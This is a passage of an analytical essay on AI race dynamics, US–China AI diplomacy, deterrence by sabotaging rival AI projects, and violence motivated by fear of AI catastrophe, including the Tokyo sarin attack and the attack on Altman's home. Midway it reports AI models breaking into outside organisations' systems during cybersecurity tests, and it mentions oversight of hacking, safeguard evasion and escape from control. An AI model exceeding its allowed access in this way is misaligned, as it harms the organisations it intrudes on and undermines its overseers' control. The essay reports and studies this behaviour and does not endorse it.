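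Trump's explanation supports their first doubt. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Aschenbrenner's plan needs a president willing to give up some of the American lead. Aschenbrenner could reply that the president can wait to do this until AI is rapidly improving itself, but a president who has called second place worthless will find it no easier to slow down then.

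### Is China racing?

American companies are racing one another, and Chinese companies compete with them for customers and talent. But much of the case for an American crash programme depends on whether the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first, which is a separate question.

Researchers began to worry about talk of a race well before ChatGPT. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) observed that people increasingly described AI development as a race, and warned that describing it this way could encourage corner-cutting and conflict. They thought the talk had some basis, because research groups were competing for a small pool of talented people and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. Chinese ambition therefore can't be only a reaction to the American warnings about superintelligence that came later.

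In "The most dangerous fiction", a chapter published in 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Rendall and colleagues agree that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and actions do not suggest that it is trying to get there first. Much of the lobbying for a race comes from American technology companies, which have privileged information and would profit from government support. The US government has not raced consistently either, since it let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, which are powerful but not its best. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may yet feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting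 that it is already racing.

That last step, the self-fulfilling part of the argument, has the least evidence. Rendall and colleagues cite no Chinese decision that followed from American rhetoric. The lobbyists' interests don't settle the matter either, because people can profit from a claim whether or not it is true.

A secret Chinese programme would also leave few public traces. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that China is secretly racing to build superintelligence, and that American intelligence would miss half of all such programmes. Finding nothing should then lower the official's estimate to about 5 per cent. In the arming game described earlier, a government that expects ruin if it alone holds back will arm whenever it puts the chance of its rival arming above about 1 per cent. Finding nothing would reassure an official with that fear only if American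 intelligence could catch more than nine in ten secret programmes. An official who thinks a race would destroy both countries should hold back even without that reassurance. So two people can agree on everything known about China and still disagree about racing, depending on whether they mainly fear China or the technology.

### China's chips and China's words

In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that China had ordered few H200 chips while it built up its own chip industry, and that it was "probably many years behind". In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

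Both statements could be true, because a country can be far behind in making chips and much closer in building models. Chinese companies have rented computing power in data centres abroad. Anthropic has also accused some of them of trying to extract capabilities from its models, according to Financial Express. But Bessent was defending the government's chip policy, so he had reason to say it was working. He also gave no measure of the gap between the two countries' models.

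If China really were years behind overall, the United States could delay for a long time to work on safety and still finish first. During the missile gap, frightened Americans thought they were behind the Soviet Union, whereas today's officials say the United States is ahead and still treat slowing down as too dangerous.

China's leader, Xi Jinping, sounds more cautious than Trump. In Washington in September, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, from an investor's newsletter (Parekh, 2026), compares statements by leading figures in both countries and finds that the Americans expect powerful AI within a decade, while the four Chinese figures give no dates.

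This is weak evidence of restraint, because four statements are very few and a country that is behind loses nothing by urging the country ahead to be careful. Xi also may not have asked for a slowdown. Trump said before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and claimed that China wanted the same.

### Threatening to sabotage a dash

A government that fears its rival's AI project could try to stop the project instead of outrunning it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that governments will do this. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

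Each great power would watch the others' most advanced AI projects. If one rushed to build a superintelligence that could dominate everyone else or escape control, its rivals would first try to disrupt the work covertly, for example by corrupting a training run. If that failed, they could escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. A government that expected this would have little to gain from rushing, so it wouldn't try. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the threat more stable by agreeing in advance what would provoke an attack, and by building data centres away from cities.

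They are motivated partly by fear of how a race would affect officials' judgement. They warn that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were to fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War thought it better to be dead than Red. These officials would have very high enmity, in the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*. Sabotage prevents any country from winning the race, so officials have less reason to take that risk.

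Whether the threat of sabotage eases or worsens the rivalry depends on how much a government expects to lose by carrying it out. Suppose a government values a rival's successful dash at −100, an attack that the rival tolerates at −5, and an attack that leads to nuclear war at −100. Assume also that an attack always stops the project. If an attack has a 1 per cent chance of leading to war, its expected value is about −6, and the government should attack any project that it thinks is more than 6 per cent likely to be a real dash. If the chance of war is 10 per cent, the threshold rises to 14.5 per cent.

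Sabotage that is unlikely to start a war therefore makes a convincing threat, but it also invites attacks on projects that are probably harmless. At the lower threshold, a government would attack a project even if it was 90 per cent sure that the rival was only building a better commercial model. When sabotage is more likely to start a war, governments make fewer mistaken attacks, but the rival has more reason to think it can get away with a dash. Unreliable sabotage has a similar effect. If an attack stopped the project only half the time, the 6 per cent threshold would roughly double.

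Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the threat would keep the peace. Nobody knows whether cyberattacks would do enough damage. AI progress is much harder to measure than missiles are to count, so the two sides could easily disagree about whether a dash had begun. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research, although the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba to stop a smaller shift in power. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be especially dangerous.

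They also think leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That makes a preventive attack less likely, but it also weakens deterrence, because nobody fears sabotage by a government that doesn't believe in the danger. By the same reasoning, more warnings about superintelligence would make the threat of sabotage more believable and an attack more likely. An attack could also backfire, as Israel's raid on Osirak may have done by spurring on the Iraqi nuclear programme it was meant to stop.

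### The alarm of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

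Coxon thought his former colleagues understood the danger but kept working because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He rejected this reasoning and called for laboratories to coordinate. He wrote that preventing a global race might require costly steps such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" (Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026)).

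The post had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Others had said nearly the same thing before, to much smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the post with Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about a million.

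Lichtenberg suggests that the public was more willing to listen. Opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, largely over electricity bills. He also points to what economists call a cascade, in which people find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so we can't judge the danger by the size of the audience.

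People also had new events to worry about. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations. That month more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The alarm is therefore not a clean test of fear's effects, because politicians who acted in the autumn could have been responding to the break-ins, the voters or the extinction warnings.

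### What governments did next

Politicians in both American parties reacted within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but he and Representative Greg Casar had filed their bill about a week before Coxon resigned, according to Parekh.

Trump urged companies not to slow down. He posted that the "only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs" was a strong and smart president (AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. (His administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI.) The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside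 auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

The accord is voluntary. It sets no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that finds a serious problem can still release its model if it thinks a competitor is about to overtake it, so the accord does little to change the incentives of a race. It could help, though, if auditors find faults that a company would prefer to fix rather than have to explain.

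CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold their first board reviews by then. In October, Trump created a task force, which has 120 days to report. One question before it is whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

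The US government had begun to tighten its AI policy before the alarm. According to 444's *Trump az AI-modellek állami ellenőrzéséről írt alá rendeletet* (2026), Trump signed an order on 2 June that requires companies to show the government new models before release and gives it 30 days to examine them. The Hungarian news site called the order a sharp change from his earlier permissiveness.

By 22 September, two weeks after Coxon's post, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham was planning to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a global agreement on AI. On 30 November he set out the aims of a "Manchester Compact". Under the compact, humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and the technology should serve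 the public (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)).

Burnham was relying on advice from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute was "highly uncertain", but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, and said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). This fear of the technology came from a source with no product to sell, and it led Burnham to propose shared limits rather than a British crash programme. However, Britain has less to gain from racing than a country that hopes to win. The compact would need the agreement of the United States and China, and the leaders' summit in Manchester is not until November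 2027.

| Response | Began before the alarm? | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government preview of new models | Yes, June | Order signed |
| AI employees' call for tools to pace development | Yes, July | A request to government |
| Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence | Yes, by about a week | A proposal |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Unclear; agreed in late September | No public confirmation that the channel works |
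| White House accord | No | First deadlines on 31 December |
| Presidential task force | No | Report due in early 2027 |
| Manchester Compact | No | A proposal for November 2027 |

No government announced a race to superintelligence because of Coxon's warning. Trump's policy of dominance was already well over a year old, and the measures that followed the alarm all point, at least on paper, towards more caution. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that warnings cause races, but it doesn't show that the warning made anyone safer. Most of the new measures are promises, and the hacking incidents might have led to them anyway. A warning can also take years to affect a weapons programme or a budget.

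### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said the "next exchange" would take place by November, which suggests some talks had begun earlier (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

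Such a channel could matter most in a crisis over sabotage. If a Chinese model broke out of a test and damaged American systems, as American models have done to other companies' systems, Washington might mistake the accident for an attack. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation, but only if the Americans believed it, and a government that had attacked deliberately would offer the same explanation.

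The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is vaguer and says Xi called for the countries to work together to keep AI under human control. The pledge extends Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new pledge addresses the danger of an automated war, but it would not stop either country from building superintelligence.

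Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and the two countries are still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The new limits followed spying allegations involving Nvidia, so the September alarm may not have influenced them. They could keep China further behind and give the United States more time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner hoped. They also give China another reason to build its own chips, which would leave Washington with less control over how China uses its chips. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

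## Extreme commitments and violence in the name of preventing catastrophe

If a catastrophe would destroy humanity's whole future, almost any act that makes it slightly less likely can seem justified. In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used an estimate he considered conservative, that at least 10¹⁶ people (10 million billion) could live in the future if humanity survives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Bostrom is not a utilitarian and has warned against acting on such calculations alone, but other people might act on them.

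In a 2016 book, Olle Häggström, who defended warnings about AI against Pinker, imagined where Bostrom's argument could lead. The head of the CIA tells the president that an unidentified lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who took Bostrom's argument to heart might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

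With Bostrom's figure, removing a one-in-a-million risk saves 10 billion lives on average. Germany has about 83 million people, so their deaths would cancel less than 1 per cent of the benefit. The calculation depends almost entirely on whether destroying Germany would endanger humanity in some other way. Häggström suggests that it would, because it could raise the risk of a global nuclear war by more than one in a million. But he wonders whether we can trust world leaders to understand this, and concludes that there are some things nobody may do, however much future value is at stake.

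The moral philosopher Peter Singer gave a similar warning in "The Hinge of History", an essay republished by Common Dreams (2021). He wrote that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, although Marx never imagined that a regime acting in his name would terrorise its people. Singer did not suggest that anyone now worried about extinction would condone atrocities. He advised them to choose methods that also help people alive today, such as reducing poverty and improving education, which would be worth doing even if this century is not a turning point.

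Singer's comparison is imperfect. Lenin and the Nazis told their followers from the start which people stood in the way of a better world, whereas people who fear extinction have no enemy until someone decides who is causing the danger. His advice is also hard to apply to AI, since lifting people out of poverty will not make an AI system controllable.

Defenders of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, reply that its supporters take unusual care not to cause harm. Many of them give to charities for the global poor or avoid meat. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres calls one such defence deeply misguided and notes that its author worked at an institute run by Bostrom. That affiliation doesn't make the argument wrong, but the kindness of today's longtermists gives little reassurance about what later ones might do. Singer made the same point about Marx.

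### Limits on means, and doubts about the sums

Most moral traditions forbid some acts, such as killing innocent people, even when the results would be good. Longtermists can accept such limits. Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term* describes a version of the view that requires people to do what is best for the far future only when no serious moral rule forbids it. This version might apply only to choices about charity and other efforts to do good, and would give the president no reason to bomb Germany.

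Many people think moral rules give way when enough lives are at stake, so that it would be right to kill one innocent person to save a million. Such a rule offers no protection here, because someone arguing from vast stakes can always cite more lives. Only a rule without exceptions would stop the president, and that rule would also forbid the attack if the weapon were certain to work, a consequence Häggström accepts.

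People who reject absolute rules still have reason to distrust their own calculations. In *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord advises readers not to be fanatical, act without integrity or take irreversible actions on their own. He explains the last piece of advice with the unilateralist's curse. When many people could each take a drastic step alone, whoever takes it is likely to be the person who most overestimates its benefits.

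Suppose 20 groups could each take a drastic step that would in fact do harm, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. If they judge independently and act without consulting one another, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will act. If a majority had to agree first, the chance would be practically zero. Careful thinking by each group is therefore not enough, and a group that is alone in favouring a drastic step should suspect that it has made the mistake.

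Ord returned to the subject after the collapse of FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he wanted to make money to give away. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, Ord suggested thinking of a person's virtue as a number, mostly between −1 and +1, that multiplies the effect of everything else they do. On this view, someone with great wealth and a bad character can do enormous harm. FTX had put its customers' deposits at risk to support its sister company's trades, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud later that year.

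The FTX case shows how badly someone who talks of doing good on a vast scale can behave, but it is poor evidence about fear of extinction. Ord said he did not know Bankman-Fried's motives, but pointed out that Bankman-Fried was a committed utilitarian before he heard of effective altruism, and that his concern about factory farming already gave him a reason to want almost unlimited money.

People can also justify mass killing without a theory about the distant future. Those who wanted to bomb the Soviet Union in the late 1940s were thinking about the next few years.

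### Two meanings of "fanaticism"

The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism by three traits: complete certainty about facts and morals, a tribalism that divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. The most dangerous fanatics have all three. A Nazi who lacked certainty might change his mind, and someone with hateful beliefs who was unwilling to use violence would be much less dangerous. Strong conviction alone does not make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King held radical views for his time, but he sought allies across racial lines and rejected violence.

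The essay counts fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Holocaust, Stalin's and Mao's mass killings, and the Taiping Rebellion in China, whose leader claimed to be a messiah. The two exceptions are the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo. Together, the ten killed about 181 million people, roughly two-thirds of all deaths in the 116 episodes of mass killing the essay considers.

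The count depends on several judgements. It covers only intentional killing, which excludes accidental famines, and it omits the slave trades because most of their deaths came before 1800. It also lists the Second World War as three entries. If these were combined into one, two other atrocities would join the list. Six of the eight already on it would still count as fanatical, so the total would be between six and eight out of ten.

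Other objections to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* concern causes. Some readers, citing the Mongol conquests and European colonialism, think that ideology often accompanies conquests that would have happened anyway, and that large differences in power are the real danger. Another reader pointed to Indonesia, where mass killings took between 500,000 and a million lives in 1965–66. Western powers that saw themselves as defending freedom encouraged the killers and gave them intelligence. The death toll is too low to change the top ten, but the example shows that people who see themselves as moderate can support mass killing.

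Even if the coding is right, the list shows only how many atrocities involved fanatics, not how many fanatical movements never committed one or whether warnings of extinction produce fanatics. The perpetrators of the eight atrocities mostly feared or hated particular groups, such as Jews, class enemies or people they regarded as demons. That is closer to fear of a rival than to fear of a technology. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10 per cent isn't certain it will happen, and need not hate anyone.

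Decision theorists use "fanaticism" differently, to mean preferring a tiny chance of something enormously valuable to the certainty of something merely good. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explain why this is hard to avoid. Suppose you are certain to get a good outcome, and someone offers to make it vastly better in return for cutting your chance of getting it by 1 per cent of its current level. You accept, and get another offer of the same kind. Each trade seems sensible, but after about 1,375 of them your chance of getting anything is below one in a million.

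You can accept every trade, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless, or refuse one, which they call timid. The third option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They find serious problems with both recklessness and timidity. Recklessness leads to versions of Pascal's wager, in which a remote chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. Timidity tends to require implausibly extreme caution, and some long shots are worth taking even under timid theories.

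In Bostrom's version of the problem, an unarmed mugger promises Pascal a reward so immense that Pascal hands over his wallet, though he hardly believes the promise. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour has a new mugger try the trick on Pascal's descendant, using research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

The ideological fanatic is certain, whereas the other kind of fanatic, like Pascal with the mugger, acts on a claim he thinks is almost certainly false. Many people who fear AI are neither. Like Evan Hubinger, they think the risk is substantial, and a substantial risk would be alarming even if nobody cared about future generations. But someone who kills because the risk of extinction is high is making a mistake, because a high risk doesn't mean that any one person's violence would reduce it much, if at all.

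### Aum Shinrikyo

In 1984 Shoko Asahara started a yoga class in Japan that grew into the group Aum Shinrikyo. He combined Buddhist and Hindu practices with prophecies from the Book of Revelation and Nostradamus, and predicted an Armageddon, usually a nuclear war, around the end of the century. At first he taught that Aum could prevent or soften the disaster if enough people took up its practices. In February 1990 he and 24 followers ran for parliament, and all lost. His prophecies grew darker, and the group sought biological and then chemical weapons that could kill huge numbers of people.

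Aum had already begun to kill. In 1989 members murdered a follower who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer representing families opposed to the group, along with his wife and baby son. In June 1994 they released the nerve gas sarin in Matsumoto, where judges were about to rule on a land dispute involving Aum. The attack killed eight people. On 20 March 1995 they attacked the Tokyo underground with the same gas, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. A court later held Asahara responsible for 27 deaths. Japan executed him and 12 of his followers in 2018.

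Aum is the clearest case of a group that foretold a catastrophe and then tried to acquire the means to cause one. It also had all three traits of fanaticism, including a doctrine that killing people could save them from worse karma. But its worst attacks had more ordinary motives as well. The police were about to raid Aum in March 1995, and Asahara seems to have hoped that the attack in Tokyo would disrupt them. He faced prison, which gave him a strong reason to attack whatever he believed about Armageddon.

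Aum was also not trying to prevent the end of the world by the time it attacked the Tokyo subway. Asahara expected his followers to survive and build a purer society, so the disaster had some appeal for them. His case is therefore better evidence of the danger from people who look forward to the end than from people who dread it. Similarly, in Billet's survey, people who thought the end of the world would be good supported more extreme action.

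### The Zizians

The group that reporters call the Zizians had a closer connection to fear of AI. It formed around an American blogger known as Ziz, who moved to the San Francisco area in about 2016, hoping to help prevent a catastrophe from AI. Ziz joined the rationalists, a community that tries to improve its members' reasoning and includes many people worried about AI, but came to see the community's leading organisations as corrupt and indifferent to animals. In November 2019 police arrested Ziz and three others who had protested in masks and robes outside a rationalist gathering.

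Investigators have since linked people in or near the group to six deaths. In November 2022 tenants attacked their landlord in Vallejo, California, according to prosecutors, and he shot one of them dead. A few weeks later someone killed the parents of another associate of the group at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 an attacker killed the landlord, who was due to testify against his former tenants. Three days later a US Border Patrol agent and a member of the group died in a shoot-out during a traffic stop in Vermont.

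None of these killings targeted an AI developer. They seem to have arisen from a rent dispute, a coming trial, a family relationship and an encounter with the authorities. Fear of AI helps explain how some of these people met, and perhaps why they felt ordinary rules did not apply to them. Their radical veganism and hostility to authority appear to have mattered at least as much.

One of Ziz's ideas may have made violence more likely. Ziz drew on decision theory to argue that people should never give in to threats, whatever the consequences, because nobody gains by threatening someone who is certain to resist. Similarly, a driver in a game of Chicken who commits to going straight wins if the other driver swerves. But police officers rarely back down, so a person who follows this rule can turn an arrest into a gunfight.

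The rationalists had warned one another about the group for years before the killings of 2025. They feared AI at least as much as Ziz did, so this fear alone can't explain why a few people became violent and thousands of others did not.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, setting fire to an outer gate. Security staff put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*, he had told security staff that he intended to burn down the building and kill anyone inside.

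Moreno-Gama's writings suggest that fear of human extinction motivated the attack on Altman's home, though Altman first linked it to a critical magazine profile of him. Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama was carrying a document that warned of "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman and other AI executives. In it he wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example" (Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026)).

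He had also published six long online posts between January and March. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes one called "A Eulogy for Man", which blames the race to build AI on "a few insecure men at the top". The post praises the warrior, who is willing to die and to kill for his ideas. In these posts, he blames a small group of people for an abstract danger and thinks violence against them can be noble.

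California has charged him with attempted arson, attempted criminal threats, and two counts of attempted murder, for Altman and a security guard. These charges carry sentences ranging from 19 years to life. He also faces federal charges of having an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 years, and using explosives to damage property, which carries up to 20. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, and the judge granted his lawyer's request for a mental health evaluation (WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026)).

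The parents of the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's San Francisco home say that he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment. His lawyer said the defence was not seeking diversion for now. She said he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

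An FBI official called the attack planned and targeted, and the defence attributes it to a mental health crisis. Both could be right, since a person with psychosis can still make plans. His posts began months before the attack, and even if he was ill, his fear of AI may have determined whom he blamed. Without that fear, he might have harmed nobody or fixed on a different enemy.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, said violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for". Moreno-Gama had joined its public online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but had no other role in the group. PauseAI said none of the messages explicitly called for violence. In December he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned.

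PauseAI also argues that if frightened people have no peaceful way to campaign, more of them will act alone, with nobody to support or restrain them. This is plausible, though PauseAI has an interest in saying so because it organises peaceful campaigns. Moreno-Gama had access to such a group, which warned him, but prosecutors say he still carried out an attack.

### How rare such violence is

About a third of the Americans in Billet's survey expected the world to end in their lifetime. If that is roughly true of the whole country, about 85 million adults believe it. If the belief led one in 10,000 of them to commit an act of violence each year, there would be about 8,500 attacks annually, too many to go unnoticed.

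Fewer people fear extinction from AI, and nobody has a reliable count of those who take it seriously. If there are only a million in the United States, and they commit one serious attack a year because of that fear, that would add one attack per million people a year, compared with roughly 50 homicides per million in the country as a whole. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because the authorities don't publicise every threat or failed plot, or lower, because some apparent attacks have nothing to do with AI. Two days after the firebombing, somebody fired a gun from a car near Altman's house, and police arrested two people on suspicion of firing it negligently.

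Even approval of violence is a poor predictor of who will commit it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates, mostly from opinion polls, that 500 million to a billion people could count as fanatics. Very few of them have ever attacked anyone.

Violence was far more common inside Aum. Prosecutors charged nearly 200 of its about 10,000 members in Japan, or about 2 per cent, although many of the charges were for lesser crimes. Several members of the much smaller circle around Ziz face serious charges. Both groups cut people off from outsiders who might have disagreed with them, and both had a leader whose views carried great weight. Isolation and obedience therefore seem to matter more than the belief that a catastrophe is coming. Such groups may also attract angry or troubled people, so isolation may not explain the whole difference.

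### Whether violence makes catastrophe more likely

Aum raised the risk of a large disaster more directly than any of the other cases, because it wanted weapons that could kill huge numbers of people. Despite having plenty of money and trained scientists, it fell far short of its aims. A similar small group with better weapons might do much more harm. But the danger would come from the group's willingness to use them, and sober warnings about extinction are only one possible source of that willingness. Asahara, for example, drew his prophecies mainly from religion.

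The attack on Altman's home could hardly have made AI safer. OpenAI has thousands of employees and several strong rivals, so it would have continued without him, and a company whose staff fear attack has reason to become more secretive. Ord warned that one person acting without integrity could "stain the whole cause", and an attack gives opponents of regulation a way to link every warning about AI to terrorism.

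There is little sign so far that this has happened. Five months after the attack, politicians from both parties responded with concern to Jacob Coxon's warning. They might have done more without the attack, but they were clearly still willing to address the subject. The certain harm was to the people the attacker endangered and to the families of those killed in the other cases.

Governments can act on extreme commitments with far greater force than any cult. In a 2023 essay for TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ban on training the most powerful AI systems. He wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban, even at some risk of nuclear war. He distinguishes such enforcement by states from violence by individuals, which he opposes. A treaty enforced by states would have public rules and give others a chance to object, so it would avoid part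 of the unilateralist's curse, but it could also kill far more people than an individual's attack if it went wrong.

Suppose that enforcing such a ban added two percentage points to the chance of a nuclear war that would kill 2 billion of the world's 8 billion people. That is 40 million deaths on average. If only people alive today count, the ban must cut the risk of extinction by at least half a percentage point to be worthwhile. If 10¹⁶ future people count as well, and humanity would recover fully from the war, a cut of less than a millionth of a percentage point would be enough. Counting future people therefore means that the ban needs almost no evidence in its favour, when it would otherwise need strong evidence.

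That conclusion changes if nuclear war could end humanity. If the war had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the ban would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.002 percentage points, roughly 5,000 times the reduction otherwise needed. Anyone who cares about the distant future therefore has a strong reason to check whether a drastic remedy has even a small chance of causing extinction.
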